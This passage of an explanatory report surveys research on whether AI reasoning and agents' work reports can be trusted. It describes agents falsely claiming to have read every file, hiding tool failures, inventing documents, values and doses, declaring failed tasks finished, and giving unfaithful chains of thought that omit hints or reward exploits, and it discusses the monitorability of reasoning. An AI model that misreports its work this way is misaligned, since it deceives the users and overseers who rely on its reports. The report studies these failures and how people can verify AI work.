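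The researchers also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers changed the 24% to 20% and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%, so it was clearly using what it had written.

Models seem to rely on their reasoning most when they can't do the task without it. On the easiest science questions, the model scored 96% with or without written reasoning, while on the algebra problems reasoning raised its score from 28% to 43%. But on a set of logic questions, reasoning often changed the answer and raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

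### How often reasoning models mention a hint

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the hint test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They added six kinds of hints to exam and science questions. Three were a suggestion from the user, an earlier answer by the model and a visual pattern that marked an option. The other three put the answer in the question's metadata, in the grading code or in a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to it.

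In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used the same six kinds of hints on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each kind of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the hinted runs, or about 29%. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) ran a similar test that included models without reasoning training. The table shows how often the models acknowledged hints that had influenced them. The figures for Chen and colleagues are as Young reports them.

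| Study | Model | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek's non-reasoning model | 7% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |

Reasoning training seems to raise these rates, but a single model's rate can vary widely. DeepSeek-R1's was 39% in one study and 59% in another. In Young's study, the models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that came from a user's suggestion and 35.5% of those that came from an earlier answer. The rate also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, and the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

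Chen and colleagues found that the unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so a long explanation is not necessarily complete. They also found that when training led models to exploit hints for reward, this appeared in their explanations less than 2% of the time.

People who see only the final answer may learn even less. Using a keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. He suggests that models systematically suppress it, but a simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning.

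*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider option A and find a sound argument for it. The explanation would then omit the hint but give the argument the model used.

### Tests that do not need a planted hint

Explanations can also be unfaithful when researchers have not planted a biasing cue in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in a model's answers to ordinary questions. If a model answers "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, at least one of its two arguments must be wrong. If it changes its method or its facts to support "yes" both times, those arguments probably did not produce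 the answers.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanations help predict its answers to similar problems. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, yes-or-no problems such as whether a patient has heart disease. A second model then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient, with and without the original explanation. If the first model explains that the patient's age was decisive, for example, that explanation should help predict its answer for an older patient.

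The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 75% to 82.5%, for example, the gain is 7.5/25, or 30%. Mayne and colleagues found gains of 11–37%, depending on the model. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

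But 5–15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictor models wrongly predicted the next answer after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

These are some of the best results for explanations, and they cover fairly recent models, but the problems are much simpler than an agent's work. Better prediction also doesn't prove that the stated reason caused the answer, because a model could write an explanation afterwards that still describes its habits quite well.

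*Value Leakage* (2026) examines a bias that matters for agents doing research or analysis. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to make an estimate, and its values favoured a result on one side of a threshold. It often reached a figure on the other side, then revised its assumptions until the estimate landed on the favoured side. In its full reasoning, it almost always said it intended to be unbiased, for instance by ignoring the threshold, but a reader could still notice the bias by following the revisions.

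No single test covers all the ways reasoning can mislead. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommend hint tests to detect reasons the model came up with after choosing its answer, and edits to the reasoning to check whether the answer depends on it. They also recommend rewording the reasoning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording may have carried hidden information. They found that none of the three leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) publishes a comprehensive set of these tests.

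### When a model needs its written reasoning

METR argues that a model's reasoning can still be useful despite these results. A hint such as "the answer is A" is so simple that the model can use it without writing anything down. If the model has to work something out in writing, a reader should be able to see the steps.

To test this, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer. Others had to be worked out, such as a note in a software log saying that the expected answer was the number of characters in a Latin sentence plus 4,002. METR classified a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model solved it no more than 1% of the time when made to answer immediately.

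METR examined 21,272 runs with clues of this kind. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue, and the labels for those three may have been wrong.

This standard is looser than the one in the hint tests. Suppose a clue says that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and it then adds 7. METR counts this reasoning as faithful because the calculation is visible, even though the dream is made up. When METR checked only whether the reasoning mentioned the clue, the models did not mention it reliably, even when the clue was complex.

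METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked it to decide whether the model had used a clue. o3 recognised 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those in which it had not. Even with the simplest clues, the detection rate was about 99%.

Those rates would still produce many false alarms if models rarely took shortcuts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs used a hidden clue. The detector would flag 99 of them, along with about 376 of the other 9,900, so only about a fifth of its flags would be right. The detector may also do worse in practice. METR instructed the models to use the clues, and the runs without clues came from easier problems with different prompts, so some of the differences that helped the detector identify the clue runs may have been specific to the experiment.

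The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. METR accepts that people can't trust everything in a model's reasoning. It also expects simple influences, such as a job applicant's sex or a wish to agree with the user, to leave little sign there. The hint experiments mostly tested influences simple enough for a model to leave out of its reasoning. So an agent's reasoning will probably show a complicated workaround, but it may not show the effect of a customer's angry tone.

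METR's evidence comes from models released in 2025, and METR warns that later models may need written reasoning less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind has said its new Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than past models, according to Davies and Bearman, though it still describes the model's reasoning as legible and informative.

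### True explanations of wrong results

Even a faithful explanation does not guarantee that the result is right. The refund agent might truthfully explain that it refunded $80 because it read that price in the order. But if the customer used a discount code and paid $60, the refund is still wrong.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) examined these questions separately in a poker simulator. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always made the move it had said it would make, with a mismatch rate of 0.7%. In a separate run, only 62.1% of its decisions matched a simple reference strategy. That strategy is not perfect play, so some of the other decisions may have been reasonable.

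Some of the decisions contradicted the model's own argument, though. In one hand, the model estimated a 42% chance of winning when it needed only 16.7% to break even. It stated a rule under which it should raise, then called because the hand had "marginal strength". The model made 218 such errors in 1,928 decisions, and all but one were too cautious. When Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically, the error rate roughly halved. A reviewer could catch these errors by checking whether the conclusion follows from the premises, without knowing the model's true motives.

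*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes models that reach the right answer to a mathematics problem even though their written steps contain an error that would lead to a different answer. This may not matter much to a user who only needs the answer, but a user who plans to reuse the method would be relying on faulty steps.

An explanation is therefore most useful as a guide to what to check. If the agent writes that the order had not shipped, an employee can look up the shipping record. Checking the record before reading the explanation is safer, because explanations also affect how judge agents and human reviewers grade the work.

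### Evidence that does not depend on the agent's honesty

An agent can also support its work with evidence that others can check without trusting it. In software, this is often a test that fails before the change and passes after it. Suppose a bug makes the shop refund $8 on orders of $80. The agent changes the code and adds a test that cancels an $80 order and expects an $80 refund. If the test fails on the old code and passes on the new, the change has fixed at least that case. The reviewer or an automated system has to run the test on both versions, because the agent's claim to have done so is only a work report.

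Such a test can fail on the old code simply because it calls a function that the agent has just added, even if that function does nothing useful. The test also covers only the cases the agent thought of, so a test with one full-price order won't reveal a problem with discount codes. If the agent has misunderstood the task, the code and the test may contain the same mistake. For example, an agent that wrongly believes delivery charges are non-refundable can write code that withholds them and a test that expects this.

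A machine-checked proof can show that a claim holds in every case. The agent writes the claim and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks each step, so confident wording doesn't affect the result. But the proof establishes only the formal claim, which may differ from what the user wanted to know.

For example, a shop might want proof that refunds never exceed what the customer paid. The agent proves that the amount paid minus the amount refunded is never negative. If it represented the amounts as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), the proof is worthless, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero. Lean evaluates 80 − 800 as 0, so the claim holds even for a refund ten times too large. A person has to check that the formal claim matches the intended one and that the formal description matches the software the shop runs. She also has to check the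 assumptions, because contradictory assumptions make it possible to prove anything.

When an agent quotes a source, a program can search the source for the exact words. A match shows that the agent didn't invent the quotation, but the passage may still not support the agent's conclusion. For example, the agent might quote a rule that customers can cancel orders before dispatch but leave out the next sentence, which excludes personalised items. The source may also be wrong or out of date.

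### How often citations support the text

Research agents usually give citations without quotations, so a reader has to open each source and find the relevant passage. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a set of 100 research tasks, measures how often the cited page supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports results from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. At 78%, 11 of a report's 50 citations would not support their claims.

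A report with many supported citations can also contain many unsupported ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had by far the most supported citations in DeepResearch Bench, about 111 per report, but its citation accuracy was notably lower than Perplexity's. If its accuracy were 80%, for example, each report would also contain about 28 unsupported citations.

These figures are for systems from 2025. On DRACO, a newer benchmark based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. DRACO grades reports against detailed criteria, so the 65% may not be the share of citations that support their claims, and the lower number does not mean that agents have got worse.

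Citation accuracy also misses claims that have no citation. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) instead samples sentences from the work of three open-source research systems, discards those that need no citation and checks the rest, so it can include claims that should have a source but don't. The samples are fairly small, at about 200 sentences per agent, so a measured error rate of 20% would be uncertain by at least five or six percentage points.

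A program can easily check whether a cited page exists, but deciding whether the page supports a sentence takes judgment. Even the best judge in *Time to REFLECT* missed about half of the planted unsupported claims. If the agent quoted the supporting passage beside each citation, a program could confirm that the words are in the source, and the reviewer would only have to compare the passage with the claim.

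## Experiments comparing agents' reports with their recorded actions

A program can check some statements in a work report without anyone judging the agent's motives or the quality of its work. For instance, if an agent writes that it read a file, the program can search the trajectory for the file's contents.

### File reviews with unread files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used this approach in a test they named OverclaimBench. Agents reviewed a collection of files and wrote a one-page brief. There were five tasks:

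- a security audit of a billing service (100 files);
- a security review of infrastructure settings (100 files);
- a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files);
- a check of mathematical proofs before sign-off (240 files);
- a work plan drawn from a software team's backlog (519 files).

All the tools worked, and each collection was small enough to fit in the context window of any of the proprietary models. The instructions did not pressure the agents to hide anything, and asked them to say how they had scoped the review. Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own coding tools, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

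A file counted as touched if the agent's tool results contained at least one line found only in that file. Listing the file's name was not enough. The rule is lenient, since a search that returns one such line from a long file counts as touching it. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs.

The researchers sorted these incomplete runs by what the agent told the user. In an admission, the agent disclosed that it had not covered everything. In an omission, it did not mention the gap but did not claim to have read every file. In an overclaim, it said it had read files in full when it had never touched at least one. In one overclaim, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. On the same task, Claude Opus 5 admitted that it had read 74 proofs line by line and that the unread ones were the main gap in its review.

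Of the 774 incomplete runs, 52.8% ended in an overclaim, 27.5% in an omission and 19.6% in an admission. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The table shows the number of runs of each kind. Each model had 100 runs, except Gemini, which had 40.

| Model | All files touched | Admission | Omission | Overclaim | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
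|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
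| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |

A reader who has only the report needs to know how often a claim of full coverage is false. The agent made 409 overclaims and touched every file in 366 runs. Even if it had claimed a full review in all 366, 53% of its claims of full review would have been false.

Calling some omissions "misleading" overstates how serious they are. GPT-5.6 Terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" and listed the parts it had inspected. Its numbers were correct, but it had not opened 85 of the files. A careful reader might have noticed that compiling a file is not the same as reading it, so the 52.8% figure is a safer measure of false reporting than the 80.4% figure.

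The lenient rule lets some false claims through. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol touched all 240 proofs and said it had read them all, but only 57% of their lines had appeared in its tool results. The benchmark counts that run as complete. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

### How a judge sorted the reports

A program identified the incomplete runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 then labelled the agent's account of each one as an admission, an omission or an overclaim. The judge received the agent's final message, any saved report, and a list of the files the agent had and had not touched, but not the trajectory. This was much easier than the task Advani gave his judges, because the program had already determined what the agent had done and the judge only had to compare that with what the agent wrote.

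To test the judge's consistency, the researchers had it label every incomplete run eight times. It gave the same label all eight times for 91.1% of the runs. Most disagreements were about whether a report was an omission or an overclaim, and that distinction does not affect the 80.4% figure.

A consistent judge can still be wrong, and the study reports no comparison with human labels. The judge comes from the same company as three of the tested models, including the one with the lowest misleading rate. The gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna is probably too large for judge bias to explain, but smaller gaps in the table may not be meaningful.

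### Overclaiming and missed defects

The researchers had planted one to four defects in each collection, such as a billing service that stored and returned full card numbers, or a fraud alarm with its response switched off. A second judge checked whether the agent's report identified each defect.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| All files touched | 32.4% |
| Omission | 42.0% |
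| Overclaim | 58.2% |
| Admission | 76.8% |

Agents that overclaimed missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. The difference comes mostly from unread files, and the false claims themselves did not cause the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap let their readers know that something remained to be checked, but they missed even more defects. This is partly because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot.

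Even agents that opened every file missed about a third of the defects. Some of the proof reviews show how this can happen. A model given only the faulty file sometimes restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. It also reported having checked that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one without a justification. Counting opened files can't detect this kind of false report.

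### Handing work to other agents

Many coding tools let an agent pass part of a task to subagents, other agents that do the work and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of subagents in 1,200 more runs with three Claude and three GPT models. They required subagents in half the runs and prohibited them in the other half. Anything a subagent read counted as read.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
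|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs (of 600) | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |

The paper concludes that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. With subagents, however, the person receiving the reports got fewer misleading ones, about 183 instead of 276, because far fewer reviews were incomplete. The number of reports in which the agent admitted that its review was incomplete fell proportionally more, from about 66 to 12.

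The 80.7% and 93.8% figures cover different sets of runs, so the rise doesn't show that delegation makes an agent less honest. Subagents may have completed many of the reviews in which the agent would otherwise have reported a gap. Or the main agent may have lacked information about what its subagents had skipped. According to Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Opus 5, which the paper quotes, the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

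### Browser agents that finished too early

In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran each of 519 tasks twice, once on a normal copy of a website and once on a copy they had altered. The alterations included slow responses, misleading labels and temporary errors. Every problem was one that an agent could detect and work around. The researchers then checked the website's stored data to see whether the agent had made every required change and no forbidden ones.

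The last column of the table gives the share of runs on altered sites that had failed, out of those the agent declared finished.

| Model | Tasks passed, normal site | Tasks passed, altered site | "Finished" runs that had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 58% |
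| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 85% |

These agents read the page as text. Three agents that saw only screenshots declared fewer runs finished, but 65–94% of those had failed. The paper calls the last column a false positive rate, but it is one minus the precision, the share of runs declared finished that had failed. The Gemini and GPT agents declared almost every run finished, so their declarations hardly helped distinguish successes from failures. If Gemini 3.1 Pro also declared almost every run finished on the normal sites, about 28% of those declarations were wrong.

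An agent can end a run by saying that it failed, so ending a run is not always a claim of success. Yin and colleagues searched the agents' final reasoning for words such as "saved", "submitted" and "done". At least one such word appeared in 77% of the runs that an agent had ended with a required change missing. The search is crude, since it would also match "not saved", but the result suggests that most of these agents thought they had succeeded.

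According to Yin and colleagues, the alteration with the largest effect was a forged success message, which they used in about a sixth of the runs on altered sites. The site displayed a message that the agent's change had gone through but left the stored data unchanged. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received the forged confirmation and reported the task finished without checking the order's status. It completed the same return on the normal site.

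Agents failed 70% of the runs with a forged message, only slightly above the 67% average for all alterations. They also failed about 44% of tasks on normal sites, so the forged message did not cause every failure. People coped better with the alterations as a whole. On a subset of 140 tasks, their first-attempt success rate fell from 76.4% to 66.4%.

### Agents that hid an obstacle

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, studied agents whose tools had plainly failed, whereas the agent in the forged-message tests received false information from its tools. They gave 11 models 200 tasks that were impossible to complete as requested and counted how often the agents hid the problem in their final answers.

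| Obstacle | Average share hidden | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading files is broken | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacks the necessary information | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There is no tool for downloading the file | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
| The file does not exist online | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In the third row, the agent had to use the similar file without saying so. In the last two rows, some agents invented a document, saved it under the requested name and gave no hint that it was invented. They did this in 22% of the tasks with no download tool and 45% of those with a nonexistent file. In another case, an agent searched a file for a drug dose, got the result "Dose found: None" and gave a specific dose anyway.

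The share of hidden failures depended heavily on the wording of the request. Many of the tasks in the first two rows required an answer in a fixed format, such as one of several options. When the researchers removed this requirement for three models, the share fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Telling the agents to report any problem and not to guess reduced it from 64–83% to 25–50%.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, got a very different result when a tool reported an error. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts held in a company's internal systems, such as an account balance, and made sure the tool never returned a usable value. The model never gave a dishonest answer when the tool's reply was marked as an error, but 45.3% of its answers were dishonest when the reply was marked "ok" and the value was blacked out. Across all the kinds of failure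 tested, almost every dishonest answer presented an unsupported value as the answer.

Guo and colleagues' agents also received error messages, but they could pick one of the listed options, search the web or use another file, whereas the model in the second experiment had no other way to get the balance. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When its agents were denied access to a file, they reported failure 78.1% of the time. But when a tool returned only half the rows of a table, an agent added up those rows and reported a total of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. Overall, 6–26% of the runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident invented answer, depending on the model.

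Agents also overlook faults that produce no error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), they missed a silently corrupted value in 41% of trials but missed explicit errors only about 9% of the time.

### Robots that report success

Two studies of simulated household robots found similar false reports. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, had models steer a robot using only the view from its camera and finish by reporting the result. Claude Sonnet 4 ended 69.9% of its runs with a false report, compared with 54.0% for GPT-5.4 and 24.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Between 65% and 88% of each model's false claims of success came in runs where it had made no progress towards the goal. Some other models failed to report at all. InternVL3.5-38B used up its steps without reporting in 66.1% of its runs, including many in which it had completed the task.

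In *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026), a robot had to swap a mug and a cube. DeepSeek V3.1 failed about a quarter of its 306 attempts but reported success every time. The robot also stored each report in a memory it consulted on later tasks, so a false report could mislead both the user and the robot.

### Why agents overclaim

An agent may overclaim because it has misjudged the state of the task, because it tends to end every run with a success message, or because its training rewarded work that looked finished. These can all be true at once, since training could have produced the habit of reporting success.

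The forged confirmations show that misjudgment happens. The agent had a reason to think the return had gone through but failed to check. Some of the robot tasks also point to misjudgment. The robot only had to look at an object and report its state, such as whether it was on or off, so it had no unfinished work to cover up. Claude Sonnet 4 still completed only 45.6% of these tasks correctly, and GPT-5.4 completed 72.0%.

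Misjudgment is a less convincing explanation for the file reviews. If agents were losing track of a few files among hundreds, overclaims should be concentrated in reviews that were nearly complete. But Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. The obstructed tasks are stronger evidence against misjudgment, since the agents had seen the error messages and often reported them once the request allowed for it.

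To reduce dishonest answers, Sethi and colleagues required the model, before answering, to write whether retrieval had succeeded or failed. This one added sentence cut dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87%. The model may have recognised the failure all along but lacked an accepted way to report it, or the sentence may have made it look at the tool's reply more carefully. Chen and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty in the robot experiment, where a claim of success at zero progress could be either a misjudgment or a default way of ending the run.

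None of these experiments varied how the models were trained, so they can't show that training causes the false reports. The best evidence comes from OpenAI. According to Smyth and colleagues, it blamed its o3 model's false claims on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5, which had special training against deception, never hid the fact that a file didn't exist, but it hid the lack of a download tool 72.5% of the time. The newer GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. This suggests that training can reduce false reports in the situations it covers without making the model report honestly in others.

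Smyth and colleagues also suggest that training may never have distinguished the goal of doing the work from the goal of saying it was done. If the training tasks were easy enough that models always did what they reported, both goals would have earned the same reward. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on long, tedious tasks, one with a grader that sees only the final report and the other with a grader that also checks the report against the trajectory.

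Guo and colleagues call the behaviour deception, but their definition requires only that the report look more successful than the trajectory. They accept that an agent can do this without intending to deceive. For someone deciding whether to trust a report, the cause matters mainly because it affects the remedy. Checking the database again helps an agent that has misjudged the result, but not one that reports success whatever it finds.

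### How typical these tasks are

OverclaimBench is closer to ordinary work than the other experiments because its tasks were possible and nothing was broken. However, the researchers made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaims. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which could have made the results worse for Claude models. The benchmark also has only five tasks, and results varied a lot between them. Running each task 20 times gives a precise rate for that task, but the rate on other tasks could be very different.

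A user may not need the agent to read every file. A developer who asks for the biggest security risks might be happy with a selective search, as long as the agent says the search was selective. The 67.9% is therefore not a failure rate for the work itself. The false claims matter more, because they remove the user's reason to look further.

In the experiments with broken tools and altered websites, the researchers caused the problems deliberately, so the results show what agents do once something has gone wrong. Suppose 2% of a company's tasks run into an obstacle like those in Guo and colleagues' study, and the agent hides 65% of them, roughly the average across the five kinds. Hidden obstacles would then affect 1.3% of all tasks. If 20% of tasks ran into an obstacle, hidden ones would affect 13%. The experiments don't measure how often a company's tasks run into obstacles, which depends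 on how reliable its tools are and how often its staff ask for something impossible.

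## Experiments with people who check AI work

An employee who checks an agent's work will usually read the agent's report, which may be false. The company might also show her a confidence score or a judge agent's verdict. These aids could help her find errors, or they could make her more willing to accept the agent's work, right or wrong.

### How researchers measure overreliance

In a typical experiment, one group answers questions without help, a second also sees an AI's answers, and a third sees those answers with an explanation or a confidence score. Researchers compare the groups' accuracy separately for questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong.

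Overall accuracy can be misleading because people may improve just by agreeing with the AI more often. Suppose people working alone answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the AI answers 80 correctly. If explanations lead people to accept every AI answer, their accuracy rises to 80%, but they catch none of the AI's 20 mistakes.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines overreliance as the share of an AI's wrong answers that people accept. This is the false acceptance rate of a person who has seen the AI's answer. Underreliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting a right answer.

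### Explanations of single answers

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles and tried to make them deceptive. One group saw only the claim, and another also saw ten retrieved Wikipedia passages. A third saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation based on the same passages.

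| What people saw | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | Not given |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

The explanations saved a lot of time, and overall accuracy was about the same as with the passages. But people given explanations accepted 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts, and on those claims they did worse than people with no help. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by accepting every verdict. The verdicts they accepted were right about 83% of the time, only five percentage points above the rate for all verdicts.

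Participants often said that an explanation looked convincing, especially if it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Si and colleagues tried two remedies, each with a new group. One group saw ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, and the other saw the explanation together with the passages. Both remedies reduced overreliance, but neither group was more accurate than the people who had only the passages.

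No group saw the verdict without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people relied on the verdict or the explanation. The setup resembles giving a reviewer a judge's verdict and reasoning. The same influence may explain some of the changes made by the annotators who read the Universal Verifier's reasoning.

### What people take from a model's confidence

A model may have useful information about its own uncertainty that its explanations don't convey. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 301 people, who read a model's answer and explanation and then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with confidence scores computed from the model's token probabilities, which the participants did not see.

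| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanation's length and its wording, which ranged from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". People responded sensibly to the wording. But longer explanations made them more confident without making them better at recognising wrong answers. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence.

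The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence score. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, probably because most participants lacked the expertise to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Wording that matches the score would still help a company that only wants to know which outputs need more checking.

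Matching a report's wording to a confidence score helps only if the score is good. When King and colleagues simply asked GPT-5.6 Sol about agents' runs, its scores were little better than chance. Wording matched to those scores would make the report sound more or less certain without helping the reader find the failed runs.

### Explanations that make checking easier

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person judge an AI's answer only to the extent that it helps her verify it. The paper uses a maze as an example. If an AI says only that the maze has a way out, a person can't check this without solving the maze herself. If the AI also highlights a path, she can quickly check whether it passes through a wall, even if finding the path would take a long time.

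Most explanations in earlier experiments showed people something about how the AI worked but didn't help them check its answer. For example, an AI that flagged a hotel review as fake might highlight the words that had most influenced its decision, but the reader still couldn't tell from those words whether the review was fake.

Fok and Weld compared 29 experiments to see when people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. This happened in all five experiments where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three, people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence score. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and the tasks also differed in other ways.

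They also argue that, for judging a single answer, it hardly matters whether the explanation is faithful. This seems right for the refund, but someone trying to predict how the agent will handle other customers has more reason to care about what actually led to its decision.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a similar idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's path through the maze, which always went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

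The highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes but made no clear difference in small or medium ones. The researchers think people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. The path saves little work in a small maze, where people can easily find the exit themselves, but in a large maze following it is much easier than searching for the exit.

Other results support this account. When the AI gave the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted about as many wrong answers as when they saw no path at all. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. In a small exploratory test, the researchers coloured the path blue after the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

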